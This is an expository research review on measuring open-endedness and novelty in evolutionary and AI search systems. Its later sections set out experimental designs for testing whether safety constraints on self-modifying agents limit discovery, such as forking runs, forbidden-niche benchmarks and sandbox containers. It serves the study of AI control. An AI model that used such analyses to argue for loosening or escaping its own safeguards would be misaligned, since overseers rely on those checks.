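A system shows unbounded evolutionary activity if diversity keeps growing and new activity stays above zero. Bedau and colleagues found this pattern in the fossil record, using one database of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. They never found it in Echo, a simulated world whose agents fight, trade and mate. In the Echo runs where adaptation did occur, the real system contained fewer genotypes than its shadow, a version with random selection, because natural selection removes poorly adapted genotypes. Counting genotypes alone would therefore have given random selection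 a higher score than natural selection.

Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, set out to pass the test with very simple models. In the first, species spread across a grid and mutated at random, without selection. Diversity rose until Maley stopped the run with half the grid full. The third model added selection by making parasites do better the more closely their 32-bit codes matched those of their unchanging hosts. This model showed unbounded activity, assuming its trends continued beyond the end of the run. Maley called the success underwhelming and concluded that open-endedness must involve more than the test measures.

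A single component that never changes can also push the average age up forever, because it grows older at every step. Using the median age fixes this problem unless more than half the components stay the same.

### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, replace the shadow with a simpler filter that counts a genotype only if it still has living descendants a set number of generations later. They also ignore parts of the genome that do nothing, which they identify by blanking out one position at a time and checking whether fitness changes.

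Researchers tested four measures on Avida, a platform for small programs that copy themselves, and on NK landscapes, artificial problems whose solutions are strings of zeros and ones.

| Measure | What it counts | A result |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Surviving genotypes that were absent from the previous sample | Close to zero in the basic NK test |
| Novelty | Surviving genotypes absent from every earlier sample | Declined over time in both systems |
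| Complexity | The most useful positions in any surviving genome | Stopped at 20 when NK genomes had 20 positions, and at 100 when they had 100 |
| Ecology | How many surviving types there are and how evenly they share the population | High only when similar organisms had to share rewards |

The ecology measure is the Shannon entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the population belonging to type $i$. Two equally common types give 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.08 bits.

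Change and novelty differ when a population returns to old solutions. For example, a population that alternates between two old genotypes keeps changing but produces nothing new. In Avida, the measures of change and novelty were almost identical, which suggests that the programs rarely returned to old solutions.

In the NK tests, small populations were still producing new genotypes at the end of the run, when the standard population had stopped. Dolson and colleagues explain that small populations search more slowly and so have more left to find. A safeguard that only slowed a search could also keep novelty going late in a run, so a fair comparison needs the total number of discoveries as well as the rate at the end.

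*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. The NK results suggest that they apply more widely, but adapting them takes work. For example, survival is not a useful filter in an archive that never deletes anything. Designers could instead check whether later variants build on a given one. *TerraLingua* (2026) similarly traces which texts left behind by language-model agents in a simulated society influenced later texts.

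### Counting new problems solved

POET is a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged robots and trains the robots to cross them. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measure the program's progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the robots produced so far in the run and the system eventually solves it.

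The second condition keeps one kind of noise out of the count, such as a course made of impassable random spikes. But it also excludes good problems that the system can't solve.

To select courses that are different enough to keep, Enhanced POET compares how the robots rank on each one. A robot that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps, so the two courses pose different challenges. The method doesn't need a list of terrain features, but in one test it took about 82% more computation than a hand-designed measure to produce the same variety.

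The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The original version described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, while the enhanced version used small neural networks that can, in principle, produce any landscape.

### A grid that runs out of squares

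Some search methods sort artifacts into a grid of behaviours and keep the best one in each cell. MAP-Elites, from 2015, is the best-known example, and Rainbow Teaming's archive of prompts works in a similar way. Researchers then report two numbers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{filled cells}}{\text{all cells}},\qquad \text{QD-score}=\sum_{\text{filled cells}}q_c.$$

Here $q_c$ is the quality of the best artifact in cell $c$, and QD stands for "quality diversity". If 60 of 100 cells are full and their average quality is 0.5, coverage is 60% and the QD-score is 30.

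Suppose a designer sorts robots by speed and height on a 10 by 10 grid. The grid can never record more than 100 kinds of robot. If each new robot is equally likely to land in any cell, the expected number of filled cells after $n$ robots is

$$100\,(1-0.99^n),$$

which is 63 after 100 robots, 95 after 300 and more than 99 after 500. The curve levels off even if every robot works on a new principle. The first robot that can swim lands in the cell for its speed and height, which is probably already full. The QD-score may keep rising as better robots replace worse ones, but it would give a swimmer no credit for swimming.

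In the Chromaria experiments, two of the four conditions reached the maximum of 216 colour combinations, so the count couldn't show which of the two had produced more variety.

A finer grid takes longer to reach its ceiling, but noise can fill it more easily. Suppose the designer measures one robot repeatedly, and measurement errors spread its results over a tenth of the range on each axis. On the 10 by 10 grid, this robot fills between one and four cells. On a 100 by 100 grid, it can fill about 100.

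*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) distinguishes variation, which is change that an existing model of the system can describe, from innovation, which requires a change to the model itself. A grid with fixed axes can record only variation.

### When noise looks like endless novelty

A program that outputs random strings of 1,000 bits will almost certainly never repeat itself, so a count of distinct artifacts rises by one with every output. Measuring the distance between strings doesn't help much, because two random strings differ in about 500 positions. Even after a million strings, a new one still differs from its nearest predecessor in more than 400. A novelty score based on the nearest neighbour would therefore stay high for as long as the program ran.

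A better distance measure can remove some false novelty. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures each solution's distance from the most similar earlier one. For routes that visit a set of cities and return to the start, it compares which pairs of cities each route directly connects. Listing the same route from another starting city then adds no novelty, although the text differs.

Another approach, based on Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, is to test whether an observer can learn from the artifacts. A researcher can train a predictor on the first 100 artifacts, freeze it and measure its errors on later batches, then repeat this with longer histories. The numbers below are invented to show what an open-ended system might produce.

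| Artifacts used for training | Error on 101–200 | Error on 201–300 | Error on 301–400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| First 200 | – | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| First 300 | – | – | 0.22 |

Errors rise from left to right, so later artifacts are harder for a frozen predictor to predict. They fall from top to bottom, so more experience improves prediction. For the random strings, every entry would be about 0.5, so the program would fail both tests.

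A predictor too weak to find a pattern will treat it as noise. An error rate also can't exceed 100%, so once a frozen predictor gets almost everything wrong, its error levels off even if the artifacts keep getting stranger. A random walk also passes both tests, as the earlier example showed.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) explains that data can be described by a program plus the extra bits needed for whatever the program can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes this total shortest while running within a time limit. Random strings have almost no epiplexity, and neither does a random walk, because "add or subtract one at random" describes its structure completely however long it runs. Epiplexity doesn't indicate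 whether the structure is useful, so someone still has to decide which patterns matter.

### Embeddings as observers

Many recent measures use an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a picture or text so that similar items get similar lists. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score simulations by

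$$S=\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\langle z_T,z_{T'}\rangle\right],$$

where $z_T$ is the embedding of the image at time $T$ and the angle brackets measure similarity. The formula finds the most similar earlier image for each new one and averages those similarities. A low $S$ means that the simulation keeps producing images unlike its past.

"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" scored all 262,144 rules in a family of simple grid simulations for continuing novelty. Conway's Game of Life, famous for the complex patterns that grow from its simple rules, came in the top 5%. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the score, since up to about 13,000 other rules could have scored higher. In a separate search for varied simulations, using CLIP or another image model to compare simulations found a set that looked more varied to the human eye than comparing raw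 pixels did.

Embeddings also limit how much novelty can be measured. In two dimensions, at most ten directions can all be at least 36 degrees apart. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions has room for vastly more, but still a finite number, so an endless sequence can't keep every new artifact at least a fixed distance from all the earlier ones. In practice, a more serious problem is that embeddings omit information. CLIP encodes only the picture, so it can't detect a new mechanism that produces a familiar image.

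*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns that text embeddings can mix up content and style. A novelty measure based on them may then score an old idea as new because its style is unusual, or miss a new idea written in standard prose.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared novelty scores from three text embeddings with those from a language-model judge. The correlations were 0.90 to 0.92 when scores were averaged over each experimental condition, but only 0.68 to 0.70 for single responses. Embeddings may therefore be good enough to compare two versions of a system but too unreliable to decide whether to keep a particular artifact. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system for evolving programs that uses an embedding only to flag near-duplicates, then uses a language model to check whether each one is meaningfully new.

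### Language models as judges

Unlike a grid, a language-model judge can recognise kinds of novelty that nobody listed in advance. In TerraLingua, a judge read the earlier texts and rated each new one from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged five ratings to reduce random variation, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that all five share.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested whether six AI judges could tell more novel research ideas from less novel ones. The more novel ideas came from conference papers whose originality reviewers had praised, and the others came from papers whose originality reviewers had disputed or from a language model. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, without saying which, could reverse more than half its verdicts on identical pairs. Removing a warning against trivial contributions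 from the instructions raised one judge's accuracy score from 69 to 82 and lowered another's from 78 to 70. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little. The judges were older than the leading models of late 2026, so newer ones may be more consistent.

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that LLM judges rated research questions written by language models as highly novel and preferred them to questions from published papers. Human experts preferred the published questions and found many of the generated ones narrow. The comparison favoured the language models because it set the best of five generated questions against one published question. If scores were random and never tied, the best of five would win 83% of the time. But this advantage can't easily explain why experts and LLM judges disagreed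 about the same questions.

Other biases could distort a long record of novelty. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) found that two models favoured answers labelled "new" over answers labelled "old", so designers should hide artifacts' dates from a judge. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a bias towards "medium" novelty. If a judge gave every artifact 3 out of 5, the scores would stay flat even if a system was becoming more inventive, and their running total would rise steadily even if the system was repeating itself.

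### What a plateau can show

Dolson and colleagues warn against judging by eye whether a curve has levelled off. For example, a system that has found $100\log_{10} n$ kinds of artifact after $n$ attempts finds 300 in the first thousand attempts and only 100 more in the next nine thousand. The curve looks almost flat, but it rises without limit. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has a limit. This is more reliable, though data from a short run may fit curves with and without a limit equally well. Bedau and colleagues would still classify the growth in this example as bounded, because their definition of "unbounded" requires growth at least proportional to time.

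Even a real plateau can have several causes:

- **The search** may keep proposing similar things. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model that repeatedly rewrites programs steers them towards the standard forms it saw in training.
- **The environment** may have nothing more to offer. Wang and colleagues blame the original POET's plateau on its limited supply of obstacles. But Enhanced POET changed the search method as well as the courses, so the comparison alone doesn't prove this.
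- **The computing budget** may be too small. Wang and colleagues attribute Enhanced POET's slight slowdown to harder courses, which take more training to solve. If each course takes twice as much training as before, the count rises half as fast for the same computation, even if the system can still solve every course.
- **The measure** may have reached its ceiling, as in the 10 by 10 grid.

A plateau by itself shows only that a system, with a given budget, has stopped producing more of what the measure counts, not that a safeguard is responsible. Nor does a rising curve show that a safeguard is harmless. A system that designs robots may keep filling a grid with new combinations of speed and height while a fixed rule prevents it from ever building a robot that swims.

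## Which experiments show that a fixed assumption is limiting exploration?

To find out whether a safeguard is causing a plateau, researchers have to change only that safeguard and see whether the system discovers more. They have run many experiments like this on assumptions unrelated to safety, and the same methods and pitfalls apply to safeguards.

### What removing human assumptions has gained

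AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games before it played against itself. Its designers also gave it hand-made descriptions of board positions. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with random play, and its only input was the stones on the board. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

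DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained the new network to imitate human experts. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program beat it after only a day of training. People still supplied the rules of Go, the tree search and a type of network suited to grids. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that later self-play programs for Go and chess also kept a fixed, human-designed learning algorithm.

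AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change. People still chose the operations, the tasks and the division of each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, call the amount of computation AutoML-Zero needs prohibitive.

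*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* investigated whether a machine could find alternatives to basic human concepts such as the value function, which estimates future reward. A later paper, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Farquhar et al., 2025), automated the discovery of the rule by which an agent learns from rewards. The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on Atari games, where 1 is roughly human level. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, this beat earlier hand-designed rules.

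The search for Disco57 used Atari games, so its success on unfamiliar benchmarks such as NetHack is better evidence of a general improvement than its Atari results. Oh and colleagues found that the rule had learned to predict useful things, including upcoming large rewards. People still chose the training games, the search method and the goal of maximising reward.

All three projects removed some assumptions and kept others. They are also famous successes, so we can't infer from them how often removing a human assumption helps.

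### Freeing one component at equal compute

The most direct test is to run a system twice, once with a component fixed and once with it free to change. Jeong and colleagues did this with AgentNAS, a system in which a language model designs neural networks. In one version, the model had to keep the first network it proposed and could change only the training recipe, such as the learning rate. In the other, it could also change the network. Each version could use up to 160 evaluations.

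| Task | Test error, network fixed | Test error, network free |
|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 68.41% | 45.08% |
| Images cut into tiles | 57.23% | 11.20% |
| Chess results | 40.93% | 33.84% |
| Hand gestures | 10.32% | 8.35% |
| Fluid flow | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Language identification | 0.27% | 0.85% |

Keeping the network fixed limited the system's performance on most tasks. On language identification, however, the free version did worse on the test, even though its validation error had fallen from 9.98% to 5.98%. Freeing a component gives a search more ways to overfit the data that guides it, so researchers need to compare the two versions on separate test data that neither can optimise against.

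Two systems given the same number of evaluations can use different amounts of compute, because a larger network takes longer to train. Hyperagents has a similar problem because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues counted iterations, and an evolved agent can call its language model more often in each one. Suppose a system with a freed component makes 60 discoveries in 100 iterations, and one with that component frozen makes 40. If each of the freed system's iterations uses twice as much compute, and the frozen system reaches 60 after 200 iterations, both need the same compute to make 60 discoveries, so freeing the component has gained nothing. Plotting discoveries against total compute would show this.

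### Comparing with random search

Comparing a search method with random search can show whether the method's designers have already made most of the important choices. An example came in 2019 from neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks by choosing from a space of possible networks that people define beforehand.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each combination, they trained eight networks chosen by the method and eight drawn at random from the same space. They then calculated the relative improvement,

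$$RI = 100\times\frac{\text{Acc}_m-\text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r},$$

where $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the chosen networks and $\text{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones. The results ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random networks did better.

The researchers then trained 214 random networks from the most commonly used space. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. A perfect search among these networks could therefore beat the average by only about half a percentage point, but changing the training procedure could alter accuracy by more than three points.

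*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared search methods on a language task, using similar amounts of computing and measuring perplexity, a prediction error for which lower is better. DARTS, a leading search method, had a published score of 55.7. Random search reached 56.4 when it stopped training poor candidates early, and 55.5 in another version where candidates shared weights. Repeating the weight-sharing version with new random seeds gave 56.5. Its two runs therefore differed by 1.0, more than the 0.2 between the best random result and DARTS.

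When random search does as well as a sophisticated method, the space may be too narrow for the choice of method to matter, or the sophisticated method may be poor. The spread of the random scores helps to distinguish these cases. In the space that Yang and colleagues studied, the spread was tiny. By contrast, random search missed a better network in NASBench-101, a benchmark of networks with known scores. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search averaged 93.66% there after training 2,000 networks, while the best available network scored 94.18%.

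*Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains that random search works especially well in carefully engineered spaces with many strong candidates, and less well in large spaces. For example, 100 random draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one good candidate if one in 20 is good, but a 0.01% chance if one in a million is. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) adds that random search also succeeds because performance often depends on only a few of the settings.

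The equivalent test for a safeguard is to sample candidates at random from those it permits. If they all behave alike, the safeguard or the encoding probably fixes most of what the search could otherwise vary. But this test can't show whether any of the excluded candidates are better.

### Swapping the model, encoding or starting point

Researchers have to change a search space to find out what lies outside it. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual building blocks with a deliberately inefficient set and trained 56 random networks. Accuracy shifted by only 0.18 percentage points, so the choice of building blocks explained little of the networks' performance. Yang and colleagues attribute that performance mainly to the hand-designed structure around the blocks.

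Jeong and colleagues found a much larger effect from changing the encoding. In AgentNAS, a language model designs a network and then builds a search space around it by listing alternatives for each part. Random search in these spaces reached 11.28% error on the tiled images with 160 evaluations. Random search in einspace, an earlier space defined by a grammar, reached 69.10% error with 1,000 evaluations.

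This comparison changed the starting network and the training recipe as well as the search space. In another test, Jeong and colleagues started both systems from the same standard network. The error was 21.99% after 160 evaluations in the space built by the language model, and 39.35% after 500 evaluations in einspace. They also retrained AgentNAS's final network with einspace's recipe, and its error was 17.99%, compared with 37.24% for einspace's own network. No single comparison is decisive, but together they make it likely that the encoding was limiting the earlier system.

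Swapping the language model can reveal assumptions that no change to the search algorithm would. On the fluid-flow task, three Claude models all proposed the same family of network, but the later search improved only Claude Opus 4.6's network. In the search space built by Claude Sonnet 4.6, every alternative for the most important layers used the same basic operation, so the search had no meaningful choice to make. Opus's space included a different operation, and the search selected it. Someone who tested only better search algorithms in Sonnet's space might have concluded that the network's design wasn't a limit.

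Swapping the model also changes how competent the system is. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the search made the starting network worse on five of six tasks, partly because some of the alternatives were defective. That doesn't mean Qwen's ideas were narrower. A swap also can't expose a bias that all the models share. The three Claude models agreed on a network family, which could reflect either a common bias or a sound judgement about the task.

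### Varying a constraint's strength

Testing a constraint only on and off can be misleading, because its effect may depend on how strict it is. In the Chromaria experiments, a 95% colour-matching requirement caused a large loss of variety, but there was no loss at 75%. A designer has to test several settings to see that the loss rises steeply somewhere above 75%, and to choose a safe setting that leaves room for discovery.

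Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing many combinations of selection pressures and environments in the same way, to find out which ones reliably steer an open-ended search. The discovered learning rules offer a partial example. Disco103 came from a more varied set of environments than Disco57 and, according to *Paper Notes*, performed even better, so the narrower set may have limited what the search could find. But more environments can also mean more training, so the improvement can be attributed to variety only if both searches used the same amount of computation.

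### Forking a run

A constraint may have lasting effects because it shapes the archive that later discoveries build on. To study these effects, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, copying its state, and continuing each copy with a different random seed. If the copies reach similar results while runs started from scratch differ widely, the shared history has narrowed what the search goes on to find.

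In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, one of 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 31,000 generations. The researchers had kept frozen samples, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. The ability didn't appear among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations, but it did appear again from later samples. An earlier mutation, with no visible benefit at the time, had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve.

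To test whether a safeguard is limiting exploration, researchers can fork a run at several points and remove the safeguard from half the copies each time. If removing it early leads to more discoveries but removing it late doesn't, then by the later point the search has probably lost the stepping stones it needed. A test that removed the safeguard only from a finished system would not detect this loss.

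### Hiding known discoveries

Researchers can also withhold something people already know and see whether the system finds it. AutoML-Zero rediscovered backpropagation this way. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, but only late in its training. A discovery that is easy for people may therefore be hard for a system with different biases.

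Language models make these tests difficult because their training data describes most known discoveries. For example, the agents in Hyperagents arrived at an upper confidence bound, which is already in the research literature. They probably recalled it, so the result is little evidence of what the search could have discovered without that knowledge.

Jeong and colleagues tried to limit recall by hiding the subject of seven tasks. The model was given a placeholder name and could inspect the data, but it identified the true subject only for the chess task. It could still use what it had learned in training about neural networks in general. A stronger test would use discoveries made after the model's training ended, or a simulated world with invented laws.

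Suppose researchers hide 20 known discoveries from a system, and it finds 17 without a safeguard but only 9 with it. For the eight it lost, they can check the records for whether the system never proposed the necessary idea, couldn't run the experiment, or proposed the idea but the gate rejected it. Each cause would need a different fix. But the test covers only discoveries people have already made, so a system could fail it and still find things nobody has thought of.

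### Reaching wanted niches without forbidden ones

These designs all measure how much a constraint limits exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that also measures whether the constraint works. The benchmark builds on the innovation engine, an earlier system that evolves artifacts and keeps the best one in each of many niches. The experimenter gives the search algorithm a list of wanted niches and a list of forbidden ones. The algorithm must fill the wanted niches with high-scoring artifacts without discovering a high-scoring artifact for any forbidden niche. The algorithm can control which niches supply parents for the next generation.

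For example, if the niches were types of image, the task might be to evolve convincing pictures of buses and bicycles but never one of a tank. Producing even one tank would break the rule, so the algorithm has to use information about how the niches are related to avoid lines of descent that lead there. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, in which a search finds as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

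The paper that proposed the benchmark reports no results, so there are no scores to compare a new method with. The tests of SafeOpt are related, but their goal was to find one good setting rather than many different ones, and they treated low scores as unsafe. In the proposed benchmark, the forbidden artifacts are high-quality examples of their kind, which is closer to the worry about a system that gets better at designing weapons.

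Anyone who runs the benchmark would need to report both which wanted artifacts the search produced and whether it avoided the forbidden niches, because an algorithm that produces nothing also avoids producing a tank. They should also run a search that ignores the forbidden list. If that search never reaches a forbidden niche either, avoiding those niches proves little. If it does reach them, they can use its records to count how many of the wanted artifacts had forbidden ancestors. Repeating the search with those ancestors blocked would show whether they were necessary or just happened to be on the path. This would directly test whether dangerous variants can be stepping stones to harmless discoveries, which the experiments on harmful mutations couldn't do.

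Even if none of 20 independent runs produces a forbidden artifact, the true share of runs that would produce one could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### A protocol for testing a safeguard

The test described here uses simulated two-legged robots, so nothing can break. It runs with and without a safety constraint, at both a low and a high computing budget. The constraint discards any robot that falls over, as a designer might want with an expensive real robot. This could plausibly block discoveries, because early attempts at a swinging gait tend to end in a fall.

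1. **Define the outcome in advance.** Count the distinct gaits that cross the course without falling. Falling robots may breed when the rule is off, but they never count as discoveries. Otherwise the unrestricted search would get credit for results that nobody wanted.
2. **Match the starting points.** Create 20 starting populations and run each one twice, with the rule on and with it off.
3. **Match the compute.** Measure the budget in simulated time, not in robots tested, because a robot that falls ends its trial early and costs less.
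4. **Record the results at two budgets.** If the system doesn't know its budget, the low-budget result is simply the count partway through the long run. The agents in Hyperagents are told how many iterations remain, so a system like that needs separate short runs.
5. **Add a placebo.** If the rule discards 30% of robots, run a third version that discards 30% at random. The difference between this version and the real rule shows whether it matters which robots the search loses.

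If $Y(b)$ is the average number of permitted gaits at budget $b$, the cost of the rule is

$$C(b)=Y_{\text{off}}(b)-Y_{\text{on}}(b).$$

The difference $C(\text{high})-C(\text{low})$ shows whether more computation makes up for the constraint. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the main possibilities.

| Low budget, rule on / off | High budget, rule on / off | Most likely reading |
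|---|---|---|
| 40 / 41 | 80 / 82 | The rule costs little at either budget |
| 25 / 40 | 78 / 80 | The rule slows the search, but more compute makes up for it |
| 38 / 40 | 45 / 80 | The rule becomes a serious limit once the search has found the easy gaits |
| 40 / 25 | 80 / 50 | The rule helps by keeping the search away from useless robots |
| 40 / 40 | 41 / 41 | Something else limits both versions |

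These readings need further checks. In the second row, the gap could also close because the measure can't count more than about 80 gaits, so researchers should repeat the comparison with a finer measure. In the third row, an even larger budget might let the restricted search catch up. No finite experiment can prove that a gait is unreachable, although a mathematical argument about the rule sometimes can.

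The last row doesn't show that the safeguard never limits exploration. If the robots' encoding can't describe any more gaits, removing the safeguard has no effect, but it may become a limit as soon as someone improves the encoding. Researchers can test for this by repeating the comparison, with and without the safeguard, using a second encoding. But testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Five components that can each be fixed or free give 32 combinations, and 20 runs of each makes 640 runs. At roughly $22,000 per run, which is what one full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost, that would total about $14 million.

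### How many runs are enough?

*Hyperagents* used five runs of each method and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. If two methods are equally good, each pair is equally likely to favour either one, so five pairs have $2^5=32$ equally likely patterns of wins. In the most extreme outcome, one method wins all five. Two of the 32 patterns are that extreme, one for each method, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

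$$\frac{2}{32}=0.0625.$$

With five pairs, an exact two-sided test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the differences are. The lowest possible p-value is 0.031 for a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction, or for a two-sided test with six pairs.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report several differences with p below 0.05, so they must have used a one-sided test or an approximation. When one method wins all five pairs, a common approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.043, which is lower than the exact test can produce.

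Their main conclusions still hold. The published intervals for five runs extend from the lowest score to the highest. For paper review and robotics, the intervals for Hyperagents don't overlap with those for the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the frozen meta agent or the version without an archive, so every Hyperagents run beat every run of those three systems. In an exact unpaired test, the chance of such a complete separation between two equally good methods is 2 in 252, or 0.008. An unpaired test also suits the experiment better, because there is no natural reason to pair the first run of one system with the first run of another.

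Jeong and colleagues used ten seeds and a one-sided signed-rank test to check whether the final search stage improved on the language model's own design. The improvement was significant on three of six tasks, with p-values of 0.005, 0.014 and 0.042. In a two-sided test, the last would be 0.084. Only the first, on the chess task, would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks. The single run in the main results also overstated the improvement on the spherical images, which was 6.4 percentage points in that run but averaged 2.2 over ten seeds.

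Small experiments are particularly risky for testing whether a safeguard is harmless, because they often miss real harm. If the unrestricted version has an 80% chance of winning each paired comparison, it would win all five pairs in a five-pair experiment only 33% of the time. With 20 pairs, a simple two-sided test that counts wins requires 15 wins to show a difference, and the unrestricted version would reach that number 80% of the time. The protocol therefore uses 20 starting populations.

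Even then, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the safeguard causes no loss. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. If losing ten gaits would matter and the 95% interval for the loss runs from −2 to 4, the loss is small enough to accept. An interval from −9 to 14 would be inconclusive, because it includes losses of more than ten gaits.

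### When removing the safeguard is unsafe

A designer can't responsibly give an agent unrestricted internet access just to find out how much the restriction limits exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend studying control in low-stakes systems that resemble the dangerous ones, before the problem becomes critical. The simulated robots are an example of such a system. But a rule that barely limits exploration in a simple world may limit it a lot in a complicated one, or the reverse.

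Researchers can study the real system without removing its safeguard by recording every proposal the safeguard rejects and testing a random sample in a secure simulation. If 30 of 200 sampled proposals turn out to be harmless and useful, the safeguard is discarding good ideas. This gives only a minimum estimate of what is lost, because it leaves out any further ideas the system would have developed from the rejected ones.

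Designers can also test the safeguard by making it stricter. If an agent may change up to 50 lines of code per version, they can compare limits of 50, 25 and 12 lines. If halving the limit doesn't affect discovery, the current limit probably isn't holding the system back much. If discovery drops sharply, loosening the limit might well help, but the experiment can't show that this would be safe.

If an experiment requires removing a safeguard, other barriers can stay in place. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let their agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents but kept them in containers with time limits and no general access to outside networks. This approach works for a rule that guides the search, but not for the containers themselves, because the experiment's safety depends on them.

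A simulated result should hold in a second simulator before anyone relies on it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using two simulations of differing accuracy, with the more accurate one standing in for the real world. Researchers could run the whole protocol in both, for instance with different friction and gravity. If how much the rule limits exploration differs greatly between the two, they have little reason to expect either estimate to hold for a real robot.
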